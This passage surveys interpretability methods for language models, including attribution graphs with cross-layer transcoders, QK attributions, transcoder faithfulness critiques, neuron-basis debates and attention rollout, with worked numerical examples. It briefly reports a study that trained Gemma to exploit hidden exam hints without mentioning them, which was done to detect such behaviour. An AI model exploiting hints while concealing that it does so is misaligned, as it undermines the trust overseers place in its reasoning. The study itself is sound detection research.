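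Their method scores each edge separately at each position and also includes edges between positions, which run through attention. To score the edge from "Mary" to a name mover head at the final "to", they replace the value vector at "Mary" with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient at that output. They do the same for keys and queries, which also requires recomputing the attention weights. The value score reflects what the head moves, and the key and query scores reflect where it attends.

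On the prompts about years, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit must include an edge at every position to use it at one. But a circuit that leaves out irrelevant positions is also a more specific claim about how the model works, which makes it easier to prove wrong.

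Positions are harder to compare when prompts differ in length. For example, "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and a similar sentence about the Black Plague don't line up token by token. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides every prompt into spans with the same roles, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They add the scores within each span, then average across prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas people designed. The method still needs prompts that share a structure, with the spans in the same order.

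## How do attribution graphs trace one prompt through a model's features?

The indirect object circuit consists of whole attention heads and summarises what GPT-2 small does on thousands of similar sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that analyses one prompt at a time and uses much smaller parts. The method replaces the model's MLPs with units called features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept. It then draws an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each token and feature adds to later features and to the output. This needs no corrupted prompt. But the graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers also have to check that the original works in the same way.

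### From neurons to transcoders

Neurons are already part of the model, but they are hard to use as units of analysis because many respond to things with no evident connection. One famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

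Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an early way around this. An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of these directions match concepts that people recognise. The sum describes what the vector contains, but not how an MLP produced it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an SAE direction usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a direction through an MLP therefore tends to give a circuit that is too large to handle, or one that mixes up the MLP's behaviour on a particular input with its general behaviour.

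Dunefsky and colleagues instead train a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. The transcoder has a wide layer of features between its input and output, and only a few of them are active on any token. Researchers can then follow a path from one feature to the next without going through the MLP's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, which has a set of features for each layer of the model. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations $f^\ell$ and the reconstructed output $\hat y^\ell$ are

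$$f^{\ell}=\operatorname{JumpReLU}\bigl(x^{\ell}W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}f^{\ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns 0. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one, so a feature in layer 1 can help to reconstruct the MLP output of layer 10. Training minimises

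$$\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\bigl(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\,f_i^\ell\bigr),$$

where $w_i^\ell$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The first sum measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features and so keeps their number small.

Attribution graphs are shorter when they use a cross-layer transcoder, because its features can write to many layers. For example, when an 18-layer research model smaller than Haiku had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented all seven with features in layer 1.

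Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for this 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

To see how much these errors matter, the researchers replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with its reconstruction. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement is probably higher on easier text. Even so, a model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't serve directly as an explanation of it.

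### A corrected copy for each prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for every prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model once and store its attention weights and normalisation divisors, which the local replacement model uses as constants. They also store an error term, the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back at the same layer and position. If an MLP outputs $(3,1)$ and the transcoder produces $(2.5,1.2)$, the error term is $(0.5,-0.2)$.

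With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match however bad the transcoder was, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

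The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, so the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=f_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}d_s^{\,\ell}\,J^\ell\,e_t.$$

Here $f_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J^\ell$ maps a vector from the source's position to the target's, summing over all paths through the residual stream and the heads' OV transformations.

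Suppose a feature with activation 4 writes the vector $(1,0.5)$ per unit of activation. One head, with a fixed attention weight of 0.5, copies this to a target feature's position, where normalisation divides it by 2. If the target's encoder vector is $(2,0)$, each unit of source activation adds $0.25\times2=0.5$ to the target's input, and the edge has a weight of $4\times0.5=2$. If the target also receives 1.5 from another feature and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 3. In the full graph, every feature's incoming edges add up to its input in the same way.

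The graph has nodes for active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output, adding up the strengths of all paths that lead there. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose these thresholds by hand, and a stricter choice loses more of the explanation. For one acronym prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. (This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens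 instead of errors.)

### An acronym and a sum

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". To do this, it has to take the first letters of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", put them in order, and leave out the N that the prompt already contains.

The three main paths in the pruned graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say _A" for "Analytics". These activate "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features that respond to text inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also raise this logit.

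The researchers wrote these labels themselves, after reading texts on which each feature is active and looking at the tokens it promotes. Each box in the published diagram groups several features. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters on this prompt.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group's activations in the original model and measured the effect on the other groups. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The "say DA_" group weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

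"National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show because its attention weights are constants. Their interventions couldn't show it either, because they also held attention at its original values.

Researchers can check feature labels more strictly on arithmetic, because they can record a feature's activation on every sum of two numbers below 100. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit through features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the paths combine to give 95.

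The graph needs such intermediate features because no single step can produce a feature that is active only when the sum is 5. A feature's input adds a contribution from each of the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5.

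When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which path would be affected, but not the exact answer. The researchers also found that they had mislabelled some features when they had only seen example texts. They thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to 6 + 9. Labels for vaguer concepts are presumably less reliable, because nobody can check them against every possible input.

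### How well the graphs predict interventions

Case studies like these could have been chosen because they worked well, so Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. They calculated the influence of one feature on another from the graph, then ablated the first in the original model and recorded the change in the second. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did, which suggests that the indirect paths help predict the effect.

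They then compared the effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with every further layer. The replacement model was much less accurate about the size of the effects than about their direction, and larger transcoders made this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the constant normalisation divisors are the cause. In the original model, the divisor grows when an intervention makes the residual stream vector longer, which limits the effect on later layers.

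The interventions in the case studies are less demanding tests than these comparisons. They change whole groups of features, and the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. The results mostly show that one group affects another in the expected direction. This supports the overall structure of a graph but provides little evidence about individual edge weights.

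Sometimes the graph fails visibly. One prompt used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. A transcoder's training data contains little text this unusual.

An attribution graph contains only active features, so it omits causes that depend on a feature being inactive, and these omissions are harder to notice. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for well-known people suppress. If Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan because the "unable to answer" features are inactive, the graph doesn't show that reason. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they again needed the paired prompts that patching depends on.

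### Why the model attended to "Sally"

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name. The graph doesn't show why a head attended to "Sally" instead of, say, "visiting", which is the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

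Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of it in. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions. If we write each vector as a sum of features, with activations $f$ and directions $v$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$x_q\,W_QW_K^{\top}x_k^{\top}=\sum_m\sum_n f_mf_n\;v_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}v_n^{\top}+\text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

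Feature $m$ is at the position that attends, and feature $n$ is at the position that receives attention. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. Sorting them by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to $n$'s position.

For "Sally", the heads that copied the name tended to attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. The more specific tendency requires the position of "Sally" to contain the information that "Aunt" came before it, which other heads supply. Their attention scores depend mainly on a first-name feature at "Sally" and a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names. The two groups play the same roles as the induction and previous-token heads in the GPT-2 circuit, but here the analysis also shows which features determine where each group attends.

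Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the attention computation of 3 to 10% of the heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They needed that many heads partly because other heads compensated, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2. When they held attention constant in the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

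The same method explained how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because of features at option B. The QK attributions showed that attention heads attended to that option because a "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. Weakening that feature at B and adding it at another option shifted the model's answer.

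A QK attribution explains an attention score rather than an attention weight. A score of 5 produces a weight close to 1 if every other position scores far below it, but only about 0.5 if one of them also scores 5. To explain the weight, researchers still have to inspect the competing positions by hand. In models that encode word order inside the attention computation, part of the score also comes from position, which no feature represents. Kamath and colleagues left position out of the "Sally" example, although it would matter if the text named two aunts.

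To connect these explanations to the graph, researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. Between distant layers there are too many possibilities. With eight heads per layer, a signal has nine ways through each layer, including the residual stream, and so about 3.5 billion ways through ten layers, even before we count token positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore place SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge spans only one. The part of the edge that head $h$ carries, its head loading, is

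$$f_s\,f_t\;a^h_{ts}\;\bigl(v_sW_{OV}^h\cdot v_t\bigr),$$

where $a^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight. The disadvantage is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, which was the reason for using transcoders.

An alternative is to replace attention with sparse, interpretable parts as well. Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders, whose features each travel through a learned combination of heads. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) similarly learns to reproduce an attention layer with many more heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and uses only a few of them at any position. Each attention node in the graph would then do one thing. But every replaced layer adds its own error, and error nodes came to dominate the attributions in the multi-token transcoder experiments.

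### Open-source versions

Anthropic published its method without releasing the transcoders for its own models, so other groups trained their own on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, these replications confirmed many of the original findings. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship released Circuit Tracer, a library that supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a library called Attribute. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 on the "greater than" task, which researchers had already studied with patching.

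Newer work makes the approach easier to use and extends it. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. The public Gemma Scope 2 collection includes trained cross-layer transcoders. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a Gemma model to exploit hints in exam questions without mentioning them. They then looked for unusual activity in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which had been trained on the unmodified model.

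*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to a text-to-image model, using 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.001 to 0.011 for the MLPs that process text, but 0.04 to 0.30 for those that process the image. A graph for the image side will therefore have larger error terms.

### Does training reward shortcuts?

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this risk in the Copenhagen example, where the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph left this out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that the training objective favours such omissions.

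The argument starts from a small network that researchers built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer detects whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second layer checks that both are the case. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without any active features in the second. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder thus replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, kept both steps.

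The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, which grows only with the square root of their number. If every decoder vector has length 1 and $c\,f_i=1$, a feature that writes to one layer adds $\tanh(1)=0.76$ to the penalty, and one that writes to four layers adds $\tanh(2)=0.96$. Four features that write to one layer each would add 3.05. Letting an already active early feature write to later layers therefore adds much less to the penalty than activating a separate feature for an intermediate step.

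The longer write-up on the forum LessWrong looks for signs of the same thing in real models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers, whereas with ordinary transcoders they were spread evenly across layers. But different groups had trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, and a feature that really persists from the first layer to the last would produce the same pattern as a shortcut.

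The two kinds of transcoder can also support different conclusions about the same prompt. Gemma has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after the list "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph connects the prediction almost directly to the words of the licence, which suggests pure memorisation. The graph from ordinary transcoders also includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

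This is good evidence that the model represents the general pattern and that the cross-layer transcoder missed it. It doesn't show how much the prediction for the real licence depends on the pattern, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct in that case. Ordinary transcoders aren't guaranteed to be faithful either. An example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a model that computes absolute values with two neurons per number. If one list of numbers recurs often in the training data, a transcoder can reduce its penalty by giving that list a single feature, even though the model has no unit for it.

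Commenters on the forum post raised two useful objections. One suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than true and false, because a wrong circuit matters mainly when it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers agreed that this was worth doing, but replied that two different multiplication procedures can agree on every input. The other objection was to the proposed remedy of penalising each decoder vector separately. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. So the toy model shows that the failure can happen, but the original penalty may not be the main reason early layers dominate in real models. Until that is clearer, it seems wise to build both kinds of graph and distrust conclusions that appear in only one.

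### The case for going back to neurons

One way to avoid these problems is to use the model's own neurons instead of training a substitute. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, keeping only strong neuron activations, and found that transcoders were clearly better on interpretability and graph quality. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they use gradients to trace circuits through the neurons.

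Cammarata raised the broader challenge in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, now thinks the field misread them. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the argument that the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. Cammarata blames flaws in the old network's architecture for much of the remaining confusion. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

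For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata stresses that the percentages are preliminary and depend on how weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. The 90% figure is therefore hard to compare with earlier ones, such as the 1.7% of neurons that a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated interpretable in 2023.

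In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ask a narrower question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on two seemingly unrelated kinds of input, prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still mean different things on different prompts, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt, so their measure may be more relevant here.

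They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Single neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

A graph also has to be small enough to read, and the evidence on this is less favourable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In one Qwen model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma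 3, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders had only 88 to 235 active features per token across all layers. The comparison with neurons is not fair, because the transcoders also left much larger errors, but it suggests that neuron graphs of large models will need a lot of pruning, even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

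Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that the problem has become easier. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced attribution graphs, now puts less emphasis on decomposing models completely and more on work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

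## What do attention rollout and circuit methods have in common, and where do they differ?

Attention rollout and attribution graphs both simplify the model by treating the attention weights from one run as constants. The contribution of one position to another is then a sum over paths, and rollout's formula is a special case of the formula for the edges of an attribution graph. Patching has less in common with either method because it reruns the model with altered activations and lets the attention weights change in response.

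### One sum over paths

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses diagrams to show that once the attention weights are frozen, a head no longer multiplies different projections of the residual stream together and only computes a weighted sum.

Take a model without MLPs and fold the fixed normalisation divisors into its matrices. With the attention weights frozen, layer $l$ computes

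$$x_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_h\sum_k a^{l,h}_{ik}\,x_k^{l-1}W_{OV}^{l,h}.$$

Information at a position can stay where it is, or it can come from position $k$ through head $h$. Substituting each layer into the next gives one term for every sequence of such steps. A change in the vector at input position $j$ therefore changes the vector at output position $i$ by that change times the matrix

$$J_{j\to i}=\sum_{\text{paths } j\to i}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\pi_l,\qquad \pi_l=\begin{cases}I & \text{for a residual step,}\\ a^{l,h}_{ik}\,W_{OV}^{l,h} & \text{for an attention step.}\end{cases}$$

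Ameisen and colleagues use this matrix $J$ to compute the edges of an attribution graph, but theirs covers only the layers from the source to the target instead of the whole model. Because attention weights are scalars, each path's contribution is the product of its attention weights times the product of its OV matrices.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. They describe a path through two heads as a "virtual attention head". Its attention matrix is the product of the two heads' attention matrices, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) had already used a path decomposition to study how attention-only networks lose rank with depth, and Elhage and colleagues credit it with finding the same structure.

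Rollout keeps the attention weights of each path and drops the OV matrices. To get it from the general formula, replace every OV matrix in a layer of $H$ heads with $I/H$. The product over layers becomes

$$\prod_{l}\Bigl(I+\frac1H\sum_h W_l^{(h)}\Bigr)=\prod_l\,(I+W_l)=2^L R,$$

and dividing by $2^L$ gives the rollout matrix $R$. The factor $1/H$ represents the averaging of the heads. If eight heads each copied everything they attended to at full strength, attention would supply eight times as much as the residual stream, whereas rollout makes the two equal. Rollout is therefore exact for a transformer without MLPs in which every head passes on one $H$-th of what it reads, unchanged.

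Attribution graphs include MLPs as transcoder features. A path that enters an MLP ends at a feature, and a new path starts from there. The closest counterpart to a rollout score is the graph's direct edge from a token to an output logit, which passes through no features. Its weight is the token's embedding times $J$ times the direction that raises the logit. Rollout omits both the embedding and the logit's direction, so its scores are the same for every output.

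### The three-token example with signs

The OV matrices can change the result completely, even in a very small model. In the earlier three-token example, rollout gave position 3 the scores $(0.30,\,0.305,\,0.395)$. We can keep the same attention weights but let the residual stream hold a single number at each position, which makes each OV matrix a single number too. In this model, layer 1 copies what it reads (a factor of 1) and layer 2 multiplies what it reads by −0.5.

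The effect of each input token on the final value at position 3 is then the sum of four kinds of path:

| Path | Factor | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention in layer 1 only | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attention in layer 2 only | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Attention in both layers | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Sum | | 0.30 | −0.31 | 1.01 |

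Raising token 1 by one unit raises the output by 0.30, and raising token 2 by one unit lowers it by 0.31. Rollout scores the two tokens almost equally. Token 1 reaches position 3 mainly through layer 1, which preserves the sign, while token 2 arrives mainly through layer 2, which reverses it. (That token 1 gets 0.30 from both calculations is a coincidence, since one number is a share of a total and the other is an effect per unit of input.)

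In this case, rollout's scores at least reflect that tokens 1 and 2 have effects of similar size. But if layer 2's factor were −0.2, token 2 would have almost no effect (−0.004, compared with 0.48 for token 1). Rollout would still give the same three scores, because the attention weights would be the same.

### Do paths through several heads matter?

The row for attention in both layers is what rollout adds to single-layer attention maps. Elhage and colleagues measured how much such paths contribute in a two-layer language model without MLPs. They ran the model and saved its attention weights. In the next run, they imposed those weights and saved each head's output, but added zero to the residual stream instead, so the logits came only from the tokens' own embeddings. They then repeated the run with the saved outputs added to the stream, which restored the paths through one head. Repeating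 this once more restored the paths through two heads.

The improvement in the model's loss from one run to the next measures how much each group of paths contributes. The paths through two heads had only a small effect. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such paths matter more in larger models, but did not test this.

The two layers worked together in another way, through induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came before, and that record changes the induction heads' keys and so determines where they attend. Rollout multiplies the two layers' attention matrices, but the product represents content passing through a head in each layer, which contributed little in this model.

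Elhage and colleagues conclude that a head's attention map is easy to interpret when the head acts alone, but heads can also combine through values, keys or queries. Rollout represents only combination through values, in a simplified form.

### The influence matrix also discards signs

Ameisen and colleagues use a second sum over paths when they prune an attribution graph, this time over chains of edges between tokens, features and logits. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, the influence of every node on every other is

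$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

The entry of $A^2$ for two nodes sums the products of edge weights along all two-edge paths between them, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The series is finite because the graph has no cycles.

Suppose a logit receives +3 from feature $f$ and −1 from feature $g$. Feature $f$ receives 3 from token 1 and 1 from token 2, and $g$ receives 2 from token 2 alone. After scaling, the logit's edges are 0.75 and 0.25, those into $f$ are 0.75 and 0.25, and the one into $g$ is 1. The tokens' influences on the logit are

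- token 1: 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56
- token 2: 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.44

If we keep the signs, token 1 contributes 2.25 to the logit. Token 2 contributes +0.75 through $f$ and −1 through $g$, for a total of −0.25. The influence scores are fairly close, much as rollout's were in the three-token example, even though token 1 raises the logit much more than token 2 lowers it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes rollout in terms of transition probabilities, and the influence matrix can likewise be read as a random walk. The walk starts at the logit and repeatedly moves to one of the current node's sources, with probability equal to the scaled edge. A node's influence is the probability that the walk visits it. The walk can end at a token or, unlike in rollout, at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues call the probability that it ends at a token the replacement score. For the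 prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders.

The influence matrix can still be informative because each edge measures an effect on a particular feature or logit. An attention sink with a short value vector gets small edges no matter how much attention it receives, and so does any content that the target doesn't use. Signs also matter within an edge, because positive and negative paths through the heads cancel before the absolute value is taken.

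The one-dimensional model shows the difference. It has no features, so its graph has only direct edges from the tokens to the output. If every token's input value is 1, the edges are 0.30, −0.31 and 1.01, and the influences are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62, so tokens 1 and 2 tie again. But when layer 2's factor is −0.2, the influences change to 0.30, 0.00 and 0.70, which correctly shows that token 2 has almost no effect. Researchers can also look up the sign of each edge, since only the pruning ignores it.

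*DifFRACT* ran an ablation test on 86 graphs for a text-to-image model, similar to the test in which Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72. For each graph, it ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model and measured how the inputs of the other 29 changed. The same test in the replacement model would have shown little, because the graph describes that model by construction.

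The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explained image features and 0.55 for graphs that explained text features. In individual graphs, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Predictions were best for strong influences, but pairs of features with similar influence scores could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. The scores are accurate enough for deciding which nodes to drop, but too imprecise for comparing two nodes with similar scores. Both tests compared only the sizes of effects, so they don't show whether the signs in the graphs are right.

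*DifFRACT* has a different problem with signs. To simplify its graphs, it sums each feature's signed edges over all positions in the image, so large contributions of opposite sign can cancel. A feature that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another ends up with an edge of 0, whereas the influence matrix would count these contributions as 6.

### When attention is allowed to change

Freezing attention leaves out a specific part of a head's response to an intervention. Write $v_k=x_kW_{OV}$ for what the head would copy from position $k$, so that its output is $\sum_k a_{ik}v_k$. If an intervention changes the attention weights by $\delta a_{ik}$ and the copied vectors by $\delta v_k$, the output changes by

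$$\sum_k a_{ik}\,\delta v_k+\sum_k \delta a_{ik}\,v_k+\sum_k\delta a_{ik}\,\delta v_k.$$

Suppose a head gives "key" a weight of 0.9 and copies the value 2 from it, while the other positions contribute nothing. Removing an earlier component lowers the weight to 0.3 and the value to 1. The head's output falls from 1.8 to 0.3, a change of −1.5. Of that change, −0.9 comes from the lower value at the original weight, −1.2 from the lower weight at the original value, and +0.6 from the interaction between the two changes.

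An attribution graph includes only the −0.9 because it holds the attention weight fixed at 0.9. Patching measures the full −1.5 because the head recomputes its attention after the change. Rollout has no values to change, so it contains only the 0.9 weight and none of the three sums.

The frozen part can also be zero when the real effect is large, as with the inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit, to the extent that they act by redirecting the name movers' attention.

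The table compares the three approaches.

| | Attention rollout | Patching circuits | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much attention leads from the output position back to each token? | Which components and connections does a behaviour depend on? | Which features led to this output, and through which steps? |
| Units | Tokens | Heads, MLPs and edges, usually over many prompts | Tokens, features and error terms on one prompt |
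| Sign | None | Depends on the metric; rankings often drop it | On every edge, but ignored in pruning |
| Depends on the chosen output | No | Yes, through the metric | Yes |
| Contrast prompt | Not needed | Usually needed | Needed only to find inactive features |
| Attention | Frozen | Recomputed after the change | Frozen |
| Link to intervention | Separate tests | Interventions give the scores, or gradients estimate them | Separate tests |

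Circuit methods that use patching often discard the sign of an edge's effect. ACDC measures the KL divergence from the full model, which grows whether removing an edge helps or harms the right answer. Methods that estimate edge effects from gradients produce signed scores, but usually rank the edges by absolute value. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that very small circuits for indirect object identification had negative faithfulness. It suggests that ranking by absolute value let in edges that work against the right answer, and leaves a signed ranking to future work.

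Rollout does not depend on the model's output, but this matters less when each picture has one labelled object. For that reason, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses rollout on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, alongside a gradient-weighted version that shows what supports a particular class.

### One graph for tokens and components

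The approaches are hard to compare directly because a score for the word "key" and a score for a head have no common scale. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, a method that derives both scores from a single graph. It starts with what each component adds to the chosen logit and passes this credit backwards to the tokens. The credit can be negative, so a token can count against the output.

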